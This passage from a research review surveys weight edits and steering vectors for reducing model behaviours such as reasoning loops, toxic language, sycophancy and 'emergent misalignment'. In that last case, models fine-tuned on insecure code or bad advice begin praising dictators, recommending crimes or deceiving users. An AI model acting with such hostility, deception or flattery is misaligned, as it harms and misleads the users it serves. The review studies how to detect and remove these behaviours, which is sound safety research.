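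They also trained the small model on solutions from a 9-billion-parameter model to check whether this test could detect new ability. The resulting models solved 72 or 73 of the GSM8K problems, clearly more than the original with thinking off, but only 44 to 52 of the MATH-500 problems. The test can therefore detect new ability on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 it could miss a gain as large as the one from this training.

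A single answer from the edited model is more reliable than one from the original with thinking off, but it also uses more tokens. On MATH-500, a majority vote over several of the original's thinking-off answers, using no more tokens than the edited model, gave 56.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.7 per cent for the edited model.

Yang and colleagues also tried a method much closer to the one used for refusal. They subtracted the average activation over productive parts of the model's reasoning from the average over repetitive parts, then used the resulting direction to make the same kind of weight edit. Accuracy rose from 7.6 to 27.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 13.7 to 45.9 per cent on GSM8K. These are large gains for a difference-in-means direction on maths, but cutting off the reasoning after 8,192 tokens and making the model answer gave higher accuracy, at 33.4 and 53.7 per cent.

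The repetition seems easy to find and weaken, since *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites replications in which other frontier models found the same fix. How much this helps depends on how often the model is right when it finishes an answer. On medical exam questions, only 48.7 per cent of the small model's finished answers were right. The agent's edit raised its overall accuracy on those questions by 3.5 points, and simply making its word choice more random raised it by 2.0.

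## Can unfriendly outputs be removed?

An "unfriendly" output might contain swearing and insults, be hostile (for example, by giving advice that would hurt the user), or just be cold or rude.

Removing directions has reduced toxic language in many models, though by about half at best. It has also reduced hostility in a few experiments, but removing a direction taken from one hostile model can make another worse. Researchers have made models ruder or warmer by adding vectors, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether removing a direction stops rudeness or coldness. Edits that reduce unfriendliness can also cause the opposite failure, flattery, and vice versa.

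### Removing toxic language

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used a weight edit much like the one for refusal, but removed several directions instead of one. Their method, ProFS, has four steps:

1. **Compare pairs of texts.** They took ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and generated a toxic counterpart to each. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the ordinary text from the activation for the toxic one, which gave one difference vector per pair.
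2. **Protect ordinary language.** The average activation over the ordinary texts points in a direction associated with punctuation and common words such as "the". They removed this direction from every difference vector, so that the later edit would leave it alone. They call this centring.
3. **Find the main directions.** They applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the difference vectors d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. It first finds the unit vector v₁ that makes (d₁·v₁)² + … + (dₙ·v₁)² as large as possible. It then finds the best vector v₂ at right angles to v₁, and so on.
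4. **Remove them from the weights.** They kept the top two directions for GPT-2, a small older model, and the top ten for larger models. They then replaced W with W − v₁(v₁ᵀW) − v₂(v₂ᵀW) − …, but only in the upper layers, and only in the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately.

SVD squares each dot product, so it doesn't matter which text in a pair is labelled "toxic". Suppose four difference vectors are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and SVD gives the direction (1, 0). If the labels on the last two pairs are swapped, those vectors become (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). The average is now (0, 0), so the difference in means gives no direction, but SVD still gives (1, 0). In GPT-2, ProFS worked almost as well when half the labels were wrong.

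Uppaal and colleagues tested the edit, ProFS, on prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and used a classifier to score the results. In GPT-2, the average toxicity score fell from 48.0 to 26.8 per cent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred texts more likely than rejected ones, reduced the score only to 36.4 per cent, although it used 2,000 pairs of texts and ProFS used 500.

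Centring was essential because without it the model wrote nonsense, although toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9 without centring and to 32.5 with it.

Two groups have since tested ProFS again. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, used the edited models that Uppaal and colleagues had released, while Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, applied the method to newer models:

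| Model | Tested by | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Singh and colleagues | 54.3% → 24.5% | 30.0 → 33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Singh and colleagues | 50.4% → 34.8% | 7.7 → 8.9 |
| GPT-J 6B | Singh and colleagues | 50.9% → 42.3% | 13.4 → 16.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Duan and colleagues | 45.2% → 31.7% | 10.6 → 12.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | Duan and colleagues | 46.9% → 22.7% | 9.7 → 10.8 |
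| Llama 3.1 8B | Duan and colleagues | 42.7% → 29.6% | 9.7 → 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Duan and colleagues | 42.4% → 23.1% | 15.8 → 18.8 |

In every model, toxicity fell by 17 to 55 per cent of its original level and perplexity rose. In Duan and colleagues' tests, ProFS beat DPO in three of four models on these prompts, but in only two of four on a second, multilingual set.

### Why one direction may not be enough

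Toxic language seems to come from many parts of a model. In a small Qwen3 model, Duan and colleagues switched off the 500 neurons whose outputs were most closely associated with toxicity. This lowered the toxicity score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They attribute this to other neurons, which can combine to produce the same output. Suppose (1, 0) is the toxic direction, and we switch off a neuron that writes (1, 0). Two other neurons that write (1, 1) and (1, −1) look less toxic individually, but their outputs add up to (2, 0). Removing the direction itself prevents this, because it sets the first coordinate of every neuron's output to zero.

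ProFS finds separate directions for each layer, and Duan and colleagues found that some of these were mostly noise. In the last layer of the small Qwen3 model, for example, the top "toxic" direction was associated with words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". They therefore pooled the candidates from all layers, kept those associated with many words on a list of offensive terms, and removed the resulting directions from every layer they edited. This lowered toxicity to between 21 and 25 per cent in the four newer models and damaged fluency less than ProFS did.

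The study also removed the same number of random directions as a control, which many steering studies lack. This left toxicity almost unchanged but raised perplexity even more than removing the toxic directions did. So the fall in toxicity depends on which directions are removed, while the loss of fluency may come from removing several directions of any kind.

Having the model check its own output reduced toxicity to between 24 and 28 per cent in the same four models and barely changed perplexity, so an edit isn't clearly the best way to reduce toxicity.

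These experiments also measure something narrower than unfriendliness. In GPT-2, the top two directions that ProFS found were associated mostly with swear words, and the classifier is very sensitive to those. Singh and colleagues, whose own method removes directions from the final layer, gave Mistral the start of a sentence about a woman being "full". The original model completed it with a swear word, and the edited model wrote "of it". The toxicity score fell from 0.93 to 0.0006, although the remark is nearly as rude. Most of the models tested were also base models continuing a piece of text, so we can't tell from the results how a chat model would treat its user.

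### Hostility after training on bad examples

Chat models are rarely hostile, so researchers usually have to make them hostile before they can study how to stop it. Betley and colleagues discovered one way to do this in 2025. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

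Researchers usually measure misalignment by having another language model rate each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores low on alignment but still makes sense, so a model that produces gibberish doesn't count as hostile.

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on different bad data end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. They computed each model's direction as a difference in means, and the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. They could also use one model's direction to suppress misalignment in another. If this holds generally, a single direction might work against hostility from many sources.

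Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the claim on a wider range of training data. They included insecure code and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for recorders played out of tune. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content. These are the average cosines between the resulting directions:

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
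|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

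The high cosines support the original claim only for training data in the form of advice or ordinary conversation. Training on bad advice and training on odd tastes in music gave similar directions, but training on the same tastes written as code gave a very different one.

Li and colleagues then tried removing directions from the copy of Olmo that they had trained on bad medical advice. Before removal, this copy gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in the copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent.

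The increase is surprising because the two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one should leave nearly all of the other in place. One possible explanation is the zero-point problem. If the medical model's activations normally lie well to one side of zero along the insecure-code direction, setting that component to zero is a large change. The comparison also doesn't include removing a random direction, so some other disturbance could be responsible. The experiment covers only one model, which had a low rate of misalignment to begin with, but it does show that removing a direction can help one hostile model and harm another.

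Li and colleagues also question the popular idea that the training switches on a general "evil persona". Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each test prompt were from its activations for the bad training data. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they instead instructed models to be evil, they found no consistent relationship between the two. A direction computed from instructed malice might therefore miss much of the hostility that comes from training.

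### Removal during and after training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found more evidence of a shared structure in Qwen 2.5 14B. Three copies of the model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. All three datasets consist of advice, so this is compatible with Li and colleagues' results.

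Nadaf also looked for directions in the original model, before any bad training. The model was given the same response twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Since only the description changed, any difference in activations had to come from it. Nadaf kept the four main directions for each of four subjects, including code, and found that these sets of directions overlapped far more than expected by chance.

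Removing these shared directions had very different effects at different times:

| When the directions were removed | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Throughout fine-tuning | Fell from 27.7% to 0% |
| After fine-tuning, while the model answered | Fell by about 36% of the original rate |

Random directions made almost no difference in either case. The edit in the second row is closest to the method used to stop refusals, and it left most of the misalignment in place. The edit in the first row removed much more, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, so we can't tell whether the edit blocked only the spread of hostility or the model's ability to play any bad character.

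None of the three weight edits that Nadaf tried after training removed the misalignment. After one of them, adding the directions back at run time produced misaligned answers at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf recomputed the directions, they lay about 97 per cent within the space that the edit was meant to clear. For refusal, by contrast, the weight edit works as well as removing the direction at run time.

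Removing a direction can also have a different effect from pushing against it. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They think this happened because subtraction pushes the component along that direction below zero, and training then compensates. They ran the experiment only once per condition. In two other models, they found that removing the direction reduced misalignment.

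### A few shared attention heads

Models that share a direction might also share the components that produce it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three misaligned copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They inserted each attention head's output from a misaligned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations along the misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads this way for each copy, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

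They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned copy with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. The effect was large for two of the copies and modest for the third, where restoring random heads also helped a little. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. As before, all the training data was advice.

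The edit replaces bad outputs with healthy ones, so it isn't removal. It also needs a copy of the original model, and anyone who has that could use it instead. The experiment is more useful as a guide to where an edit should act.

### Which kind of hostility changed?

A model can give fewer misaligned answers without becoming friendlier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately. Two of them, abusive content and anti-human sentiment, are close to what most people would call hostility. The others are deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

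They score each behaviour by its shift, which is the increase after fine-tuning divided by the largest possible increase. Siu and colleagues scored their edits in much the same way. For instance, if abusive answers rise from 20 to 60 per cent, the shift is 40/80, or 0.5.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and also gave them the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates on those questions, but in 68 per cent of these pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours measured differed by more than 0.20. The misalignment rate explained more than three quarters of the variation in abuse and in anti-human sentiment, but only 28 per cent of the variation in deception. An edit that lowers this rate has therefore probably reduced hostility, but the model may still deceive people as often as before.

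The problem may also be smaller in some newer models. Averaged over all 13 datasets, the shift in abusive content was 0.64 for Ministral 3 14B but 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B and zero for Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen's unusual design may explain its result, because the fine-tuning method didn't change the attention-like parts of most of its layers.

### Rudeness and coldness

Several studies have found directions for a model's manner, usually by comparing its responses under opposite instructions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed an impoliteness direction in OLMo 3 7B and found that adding it made the model's answers ruder. The effect was weaker after the model was trained on example conversations, which they attribute to the polite style of those examples. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasted opposite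 traits, such as hostile with patient and callous with supportive. Adding the antisocial directions made models more hostile, while adding the prosocial ones made them more attentive to emotions.

Neither result shows what removing a rudeness direction would do. A polite chat model's activations may have almost no component along that direction, in which case removing it would change nothing. A proper test would need a model that is rude without being told to be, such as one fine-tuned on curt replies.

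The closest experiments both increase and decrease a model's politeness or warmth. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) made text more or less polite by amplifying selected neurons. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) changed one neuron to make a character in a dialogue alternately cooler and warmer. Three raters judged that the character's mood changed as intended in 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 when a random neuron was changed.

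However, the "warm" replies were only about as warm as those of the unedited model, which was enthusiastic throughout. The experiment made a friendly model cold and then let it return to normal, rather than making an unfriendly model friendly.

Coldness is also hard to isolate because cold replies tend to be short. A direction computed from cold and warm answers could represent length instead, and removing it might make a model's replies longer without making them kinder. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reduced this problem by varying and limiting the length of the examples.

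### Steering personality with three heads

Changing a model's personality often makes its text worse. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Steering at the Source* that adding a vector to the residual stream also disturbs things unrelated to personality, so they looked for a narrower part of the model to change.

One study tracked six traits in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. The directions for these traits changed abruptly at one attention layer and stayed about the same in later layers. Three attention heads in that layer contributed most to all the traits. Steering only those heads still changed the model's personality, and the text remained more coherent than when the residual stream was steered.

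In the same experiments, suppressing a trait usually damaged text less than strengthening it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a model less hostile. But the experiments subtracted vectors instead of removing directions, and the six traits tested didn't include rudeness or coldness.

Much of the damage would not have shown up on standard benchmarks. For every trait except hallucination, accuracy on MMLU exam questions changed by less than 0.5 per cent, even at intervention strengths where the model's open-ended answers were badly degraded.

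Editing weights to change a model's personality can have similar side effects. *Personality Vector* (2025) trained a model on a personality trait, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. This shifted the trait in the opposite direction, but the model also began adding disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. The researchers concluded that subtraction had also removed some general conversational ability.

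### Flattery

A model can also be too friendly, agreeing with whatever the user says (sycophancy). Panickssery and colleagues had mixed results when they steered against sycophancy with a vector built for that purpose. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether vectors for general roles would work as well. They used existing vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. Each vector is the model's average activation when it plays the role minus its average activation when it acts as a normal assistant.

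The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. It measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion. On average, the three roles reduced this preference 68 per cent as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 per cent as much in Qwen3 32B.

The Gemma result is more convincing, despite the lower figure, because random vectors of the same size had little effect in that model. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by amounts that varied widely, so the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random average. Much of the effect in Qwen could come from disturbing the model in almost any direction.

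Reducing agreement only helps if the model still agrees with true claims. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the sceptic or judge vector added, Qwen still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without them. This is reassuring, but 16 claims are very few, and questions such as whether water is an element are easy.

The role vectors were almost at right angles to the purpose-built vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Several nearly unrelated directions can therefore reduce sycophancy when added, though Kelkar and colleagues didn't test removal. They also found that a role's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. The scientist and contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy when added in Gemma, but only when subtracted in Qwen.

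*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* reports that steering a model against sycophancy alone sharply lowered its warmth. The researchers then also steered towards warmth, using a warmth vector with the sycophancy component removed, but warmth still fell below its original level. The two traits seem to overlap in some way that a single shared direction doesn't capture, so a model edited to stop sycophancy may also need to be checked for lost warmth.

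## What predicts whether a behaviour will yield?

Testing an edit on a new behaviour takes a contrast set, a way to score the answers and many trial runs, so it would help to predict which behaviours are worth trying. Some measurements of a model's activations partly predict whether adding a vector will work. The researchers who found them didn't test removal, so a promising measurement doesn't show that removing the direction would stop the behaviour.

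### Agreement between examples

A difference-in-means direction is an average over many examples, so it can hide disagreement among them. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours, each from 250 multiple-choice questions, by the same method as Panickssery and colleagues. Braun then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each question's difference in activations matched the final vector.

Suppose every difference has length 5. For one behaviour, half the differences are (4, 3) and half are (4, −3), so their average is (4, 0) and each has a cosine of 0.8 with it. For another, half are (1.4, 4.8) and half are (1.4, −4.8), so their average is (1.4, 0) and each has a cosine of 0.28 with it. The second average is a poor summary because most of each difference cancels out.

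Behaviours with better agreement were easier to steer, in that the vector had a larger average effect and backfired on fewer questions. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, this ratio is one divided by the average cosine, so the average cosines would be about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

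Vector length explains part of this link. Better agreement produces a longer vector (4 compared with 1.4 in the example), and Braun added each vector without rescaling it, so behaviours with good agreement were steered more strongly. Length should matter less for how often a vector backfires, so the result on backfiring is more convincing.

Braun's second predictor is how well the two groups separate along the direction, compared with how much each group varies:

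d′ = (gap between the two averages) / (typical spread within a group).

The spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. Suppose the component along the direction averages 6 in examples with the behaviour and 2 in examples without it. If the spread is 1, then d′ = (6 − 2)/1 = 4, and a cut-off halfway between the averages sorts about 98 per cent of examples correctly, assuming bell-shaped distributions. If the spread is 4, then d′ = 1, and the same cut-off sorts only 69 per cent correctly. Behaviours with a higher d′ were also easier to steer.

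These are correlations, and another of Braun's results suggests that agreement isn't the cause. Contrast sets that used opposed instructions had much better agreement than those that used only appended answers, but their vectors steered no better. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours whose contrast sets are built the same way, but choosing examples that agree more won't necessarily make a behaviour easier to steer.

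### A study that found no link

Bas and Novak tested whether behaviours with a larger gap between the two groups of examples were easier to induce. Across 50 behaviours, they found almost no correlation (−0.045, p = 0.756). This result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.2, but not with a strong one.

This seems to contradict Braun, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
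|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Agreement in direction, and separation relative to spread | Size of the gap between the groups |
| Measure of success | Change in preference for one of two answers | Average trait score of free-text answers |
| Behaviours | 36 | 50 |
| Model | Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Result | Both predictors work | No link |

A large gap can be unreliable. In the example with averages of 6 and 2, the gap stays at 4 when the spread rises from 1 to 4, but d′ falls from 4 to 1. It is also unclear which gap Bas and Novak used, because they describe it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the two groups of examples. Neither version measures agreement or spread.

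The studies come closest to conflicting on whether the size of the differences predicts steerability. In Braun's plots, the individual differences tended to be larger for the more steerable behaviours, whereas Bas and Novak found that size did not predict success. However, Bas and Novak measured success by the trait score after steering, not by the change that steering caused, so a trait the model already shows could score well even if the vector did nothing. They also found that using more examples made the difference smaller but improved steering. This makes sense if part of the difference in a small contrast set is noise, and it is another reason not to rely on size.

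### Choosing the layer

Bas and Novak steered every behaviour at layer 15. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a behaviour can look impossible to steer in this kind of test because the layer or strength was wrong for it. If so, the choice of layer could also have hidden a real link between some predictor and how well a behaviour can be steered.

Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each attempt by averaging how strongly the answers showed the concept and how coherent they were. The best layer varied between concepts but tended to be one where the individual differences, measured at the end of the prompt, agreed well. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement cut the average number of attempts needed to get within 5 per cent of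 the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. This shortcut noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 model-concept combinations.

Some concepts remained hard to steer even after a long search. The researchers link this to what they call granularity, which measures whether a concept's direction changes from one question to another:

granularity = agreement within a question / agreement over all examples.

For example, take two questions with two pairs of instructions each, which gives four differences. If all four point the same way, the granularity is 1. If the differences point along (1, 0) for the first question and along (0, 1) for the second, no single vector suits both questions. Agreement within each question is still perfect, but only two of the six possible pairs of differences point the same way, so the overall average is 1/3 and the granularity is 3.

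Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores, but the correlation was moderate (−0.46), so granularity leaves most of the variation unexplained. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a geometric reason why prediction might always be limited. If the directions for different concepts aren't at right angles, a vector's effect can depend on the text it is added to.

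Hallucination had the lowest granularity of all 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, at 0.73. A value below 1 means that the direction depends more on the wording of the instructions than on the question. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that hallucination is easy to induce. But removing hallucination directions helped little or made things worse in Siu and colleagues' experiments. They used different models, and their directions came from wrong answers instead of instructions to make things up, so the test is indirect. Still, it suggests that a measure that predicts how easy a behaviour is to induce may be a poor predictor of how easy it is to stop.

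### Directions that reach the output

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a predictor based on the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output weights to an earlier activation instead of the final one. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A concept's score is the share of prompts for which the right answer already comes first, with no comparison between examples.

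Billa tested 24 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, in five models. Families with a higher peak score were easier to steer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. For example, adding a vector for a continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while vectors for whether a number is odd or even usually changed the probability by less than 0.01. Some of the correlation comes from families that score almost zero and don't respond to steering. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

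The accuracy of a linear probe was a much worse predictor of whether steering would work. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A probe can detect a concept many layers before the concept is in a form that directly influences the next word.

The logit lens suits behaviours that depend on one word, such as the choice between plus and minus. Friendliness and hallucination affect whole answers, and Billa hasn't yet tested the method systematically on such behaviours. The experiments on sign errors also showed that a high score doesn't mean a direction is related to correctness.

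### A habit or a missing fact

Measurements like these can rank behaviours without explaining why they differ. Bas and Novak favour the explanation that steering can change what a model tends to do but can't give it knowledge. Billa similarly argues that no steering method can work if even a flexible, non-linear probe can't find the concept in the activations.

Billa's results also give a rough idea of how often the right answer is present when a model gets something wrong. When Gemma 2 2B got simple sums wrong, the logit lens ranked the right answer first at a late layer 17 per cent of the time, compared with only 1 per cent for geography questions. Later layers may therefore sometimes override correct sums, but rarely correct facts. However, the lens can miss answers that the model represents in another form, and Billa didn't try to restore the right answers.

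This explains why removal can't fix missing facts. But it can also fail when the model has the knowledge, since Liu couldn't steer Llama away from mistakes on questions it usually got right. Habits don't always yield either. Relying on stereotypes is a habit, yet Siu and colleagues could reduce it only slightly. Qwen's tendency to write a minus sign is also a habit, but the model relies on it when a minus is correct.

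### One decision or a long answer

Refusal may be easy to remove because, as Zhao and colleagues found, the model largely settles whether to refuse before writing the first word. A mistake in a long calculation can happen at any step, and the steps depend on each other, so there may be no single place to edit.

Knowing exactly where a model makes a choice doesn't guarantee that an edit there can correct it. A model chooses each plus or minus sign at one token, yet on integration problems in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the edit changed 33 of Gemma's 61 wrong minus signs and none of its 79 wrong plus signs, including the cases used to choose the layers. Across all five models, it changed only two wrong plus signs on these problems, both in Mistral.

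There are also counterexamples in the other direction. Edits have changed toxicity and personality, which affect a whole answer, and the habit of ending reasoning too soon, which develops over dozens or hundreds of tokens. A behaviour doesn't need a single decision point for an edit to change it, because researchers can apply the same edit at every token. Of the four explanations, the one based on a single decision point fits the evidence worst.

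### Few components or many

A behaviour might also be easier to stop when only a few parts of the model produce it. Restoring five attention heads made some misaligned copies of Qwen much less hostile, but an edit barely changed Phi-4's sign errors, which many layers contribute to.

The number of components that produce a behaviour matters less if they all write along the same direction. Suppose ten layers each add 1 along a direction u. Switching off two of them leaves a total of 8, but removing u at every layer reduces the total to 0. If the ten layers write along ten directions at right angles, removing one direction leaves the other nine untouched.

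Toxic language is an example of this difference. Switching off hundreds of neurons barely reduced it, while removing a few directions reduced it substantially.

Removing one direction can still work when a behaviour involves several, if the model needs them all together, as seems to be the case for refusal. Removal is much harder when any one of them can produce the behaviour alone. The predictors described so far can't distinguish these two cases, because they are measured on one direction at a time. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to remove one direction, check whether the behaviour survives, and then look for another direction in the edited model.

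### What later training adds

Chat models learn to refuse after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which they learn to predict text. Perhaps behaviours learned in this later training are easier to remove because they add little to what the model already does.

A direction can appear in training long before the behaviour does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four trait directions (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. They found usable directions after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and could have missed earlier ones because their method needs a model that can already write coherent text. The evil direction reached nearly its full effect early, while the humour direction had little effect even at the end.

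These directions kept changing as pretraining continued. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the finished chat model still strengthened the traits. Later training, mostly preference training, made the model less responsive to the directions without erasing them. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that adding early evil directions to its chat version had almost no effect.

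Arditi and colleagues proposed a similar history for refusal, because a chat model's refusal direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts in its base model.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, complicate this account. They found that refusal directions computed separately in base and chat models were quite different. A direction from a chat model worked in its base model, but one from a base model had only a limited effect in the chat model. Truthfulness directions, however, were very similar before and after post-training, and transferred well.

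Both results about refusal can be true. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts in the base model differ by (1, 4). These averages are 1 apart along (1, 0), so the chat model's direction separates the two groups. But the cosine between (1, 4) and (1, 0) is only 0.24, and removing the base model's direction would leave 97 per cent of the chat model's refusal direction in place. On this view, safety training uses a distinction already present in the base model, but also changes which part of it leads to refusal.

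The contrast between refusal and truthfulness fits the idea that later training makes a behaviour easier to remove. Refusal changed a lot in later training and is easy to remove, while the truthfulness direction hardly changed and removing it does little to reduce hallucination. But other results don't fit this pattern. ProFS greatly reduced toxicity in GPT-2, which learned toxic language in pretraining and had no chat training. A hostile persona comes from later training, but in Nadaf's experiment, removing shared persona directions after that training left most of the misalignment in place.

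### From more to less tractable

None of the four explanations is enough to rank behaviours without looking at the experiments. It also matters whether the model needs the same direction when it behaves well. Removing the refusal direction on every prompt is fine if the goal is a model that never refuses, but a model cured of sign errors must still write minus signs, so removing a direction it needs for them would make correct answers wrong.

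The table ranks nine behaviours by how much an edit along one or a few directions is likely to reduce them without doing comparable harm. "Inference" means the ranking rests partly on how models work and not on a direct test. The last column gives the confidence in each behaviour's rank.

| Behaviour | Reason for its position | Kind of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal | The model can already answer, and a second direction helps to protect justified refusals | Removal | High |
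| Toxic language | Removing a few directions reduces it, while removing random ones barely does | Removal | High for swearing, low for rudeness |
| Trained-in hostile persona | Removing the model's own direction helps, but removing another model's can make it worse | Removal | Medium |
| Sycophancy | Several different directions reduce it, but the model may also become less warm | Addition and subtraction | Low |
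| Ignoring supplied text | The answer is in the prompt, but results vary between models and methods | Removal and addition | Low |
| Bluffing | The model needs a stronger tendency to decline, which also costs right answers | Removal (makes it worse) and addition | Medium |
| A specific sign habit | The edit often changes correct signs as well as wrong ones | Reversing or removing part of a direction | Medium |
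| General maths errors | Errors have different causes, and the right answer is often not available | Addition and inference | Medium |
| Missing facts | Removing part of an activation can't supply a fact | Addition and inference | High |

The ranking is least certain in the middle of the table. Ignoring supplied text ranks above bluffing because removing a direction more than halved Gemma's hallucinations on self-contradictory passages, whereas removing the direction for unknown names makes a model bluff more. But the Gemma result comes from one model and depended on conditional steering, so tests on several more models could easily change the order.

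Sycophancy's placement could also change, because it rests on experiments that added or subtracted vectors. Removing a direction might have no effect on flattery even if subtracting it reduces flattery. This would be simple to test on models that already flatter their users.

General maths errors rank above missing facts because models sometimes give a wrong answer to a sum even when they have the right one. This row excludes habits such as endless repetition, which edits can weaken.
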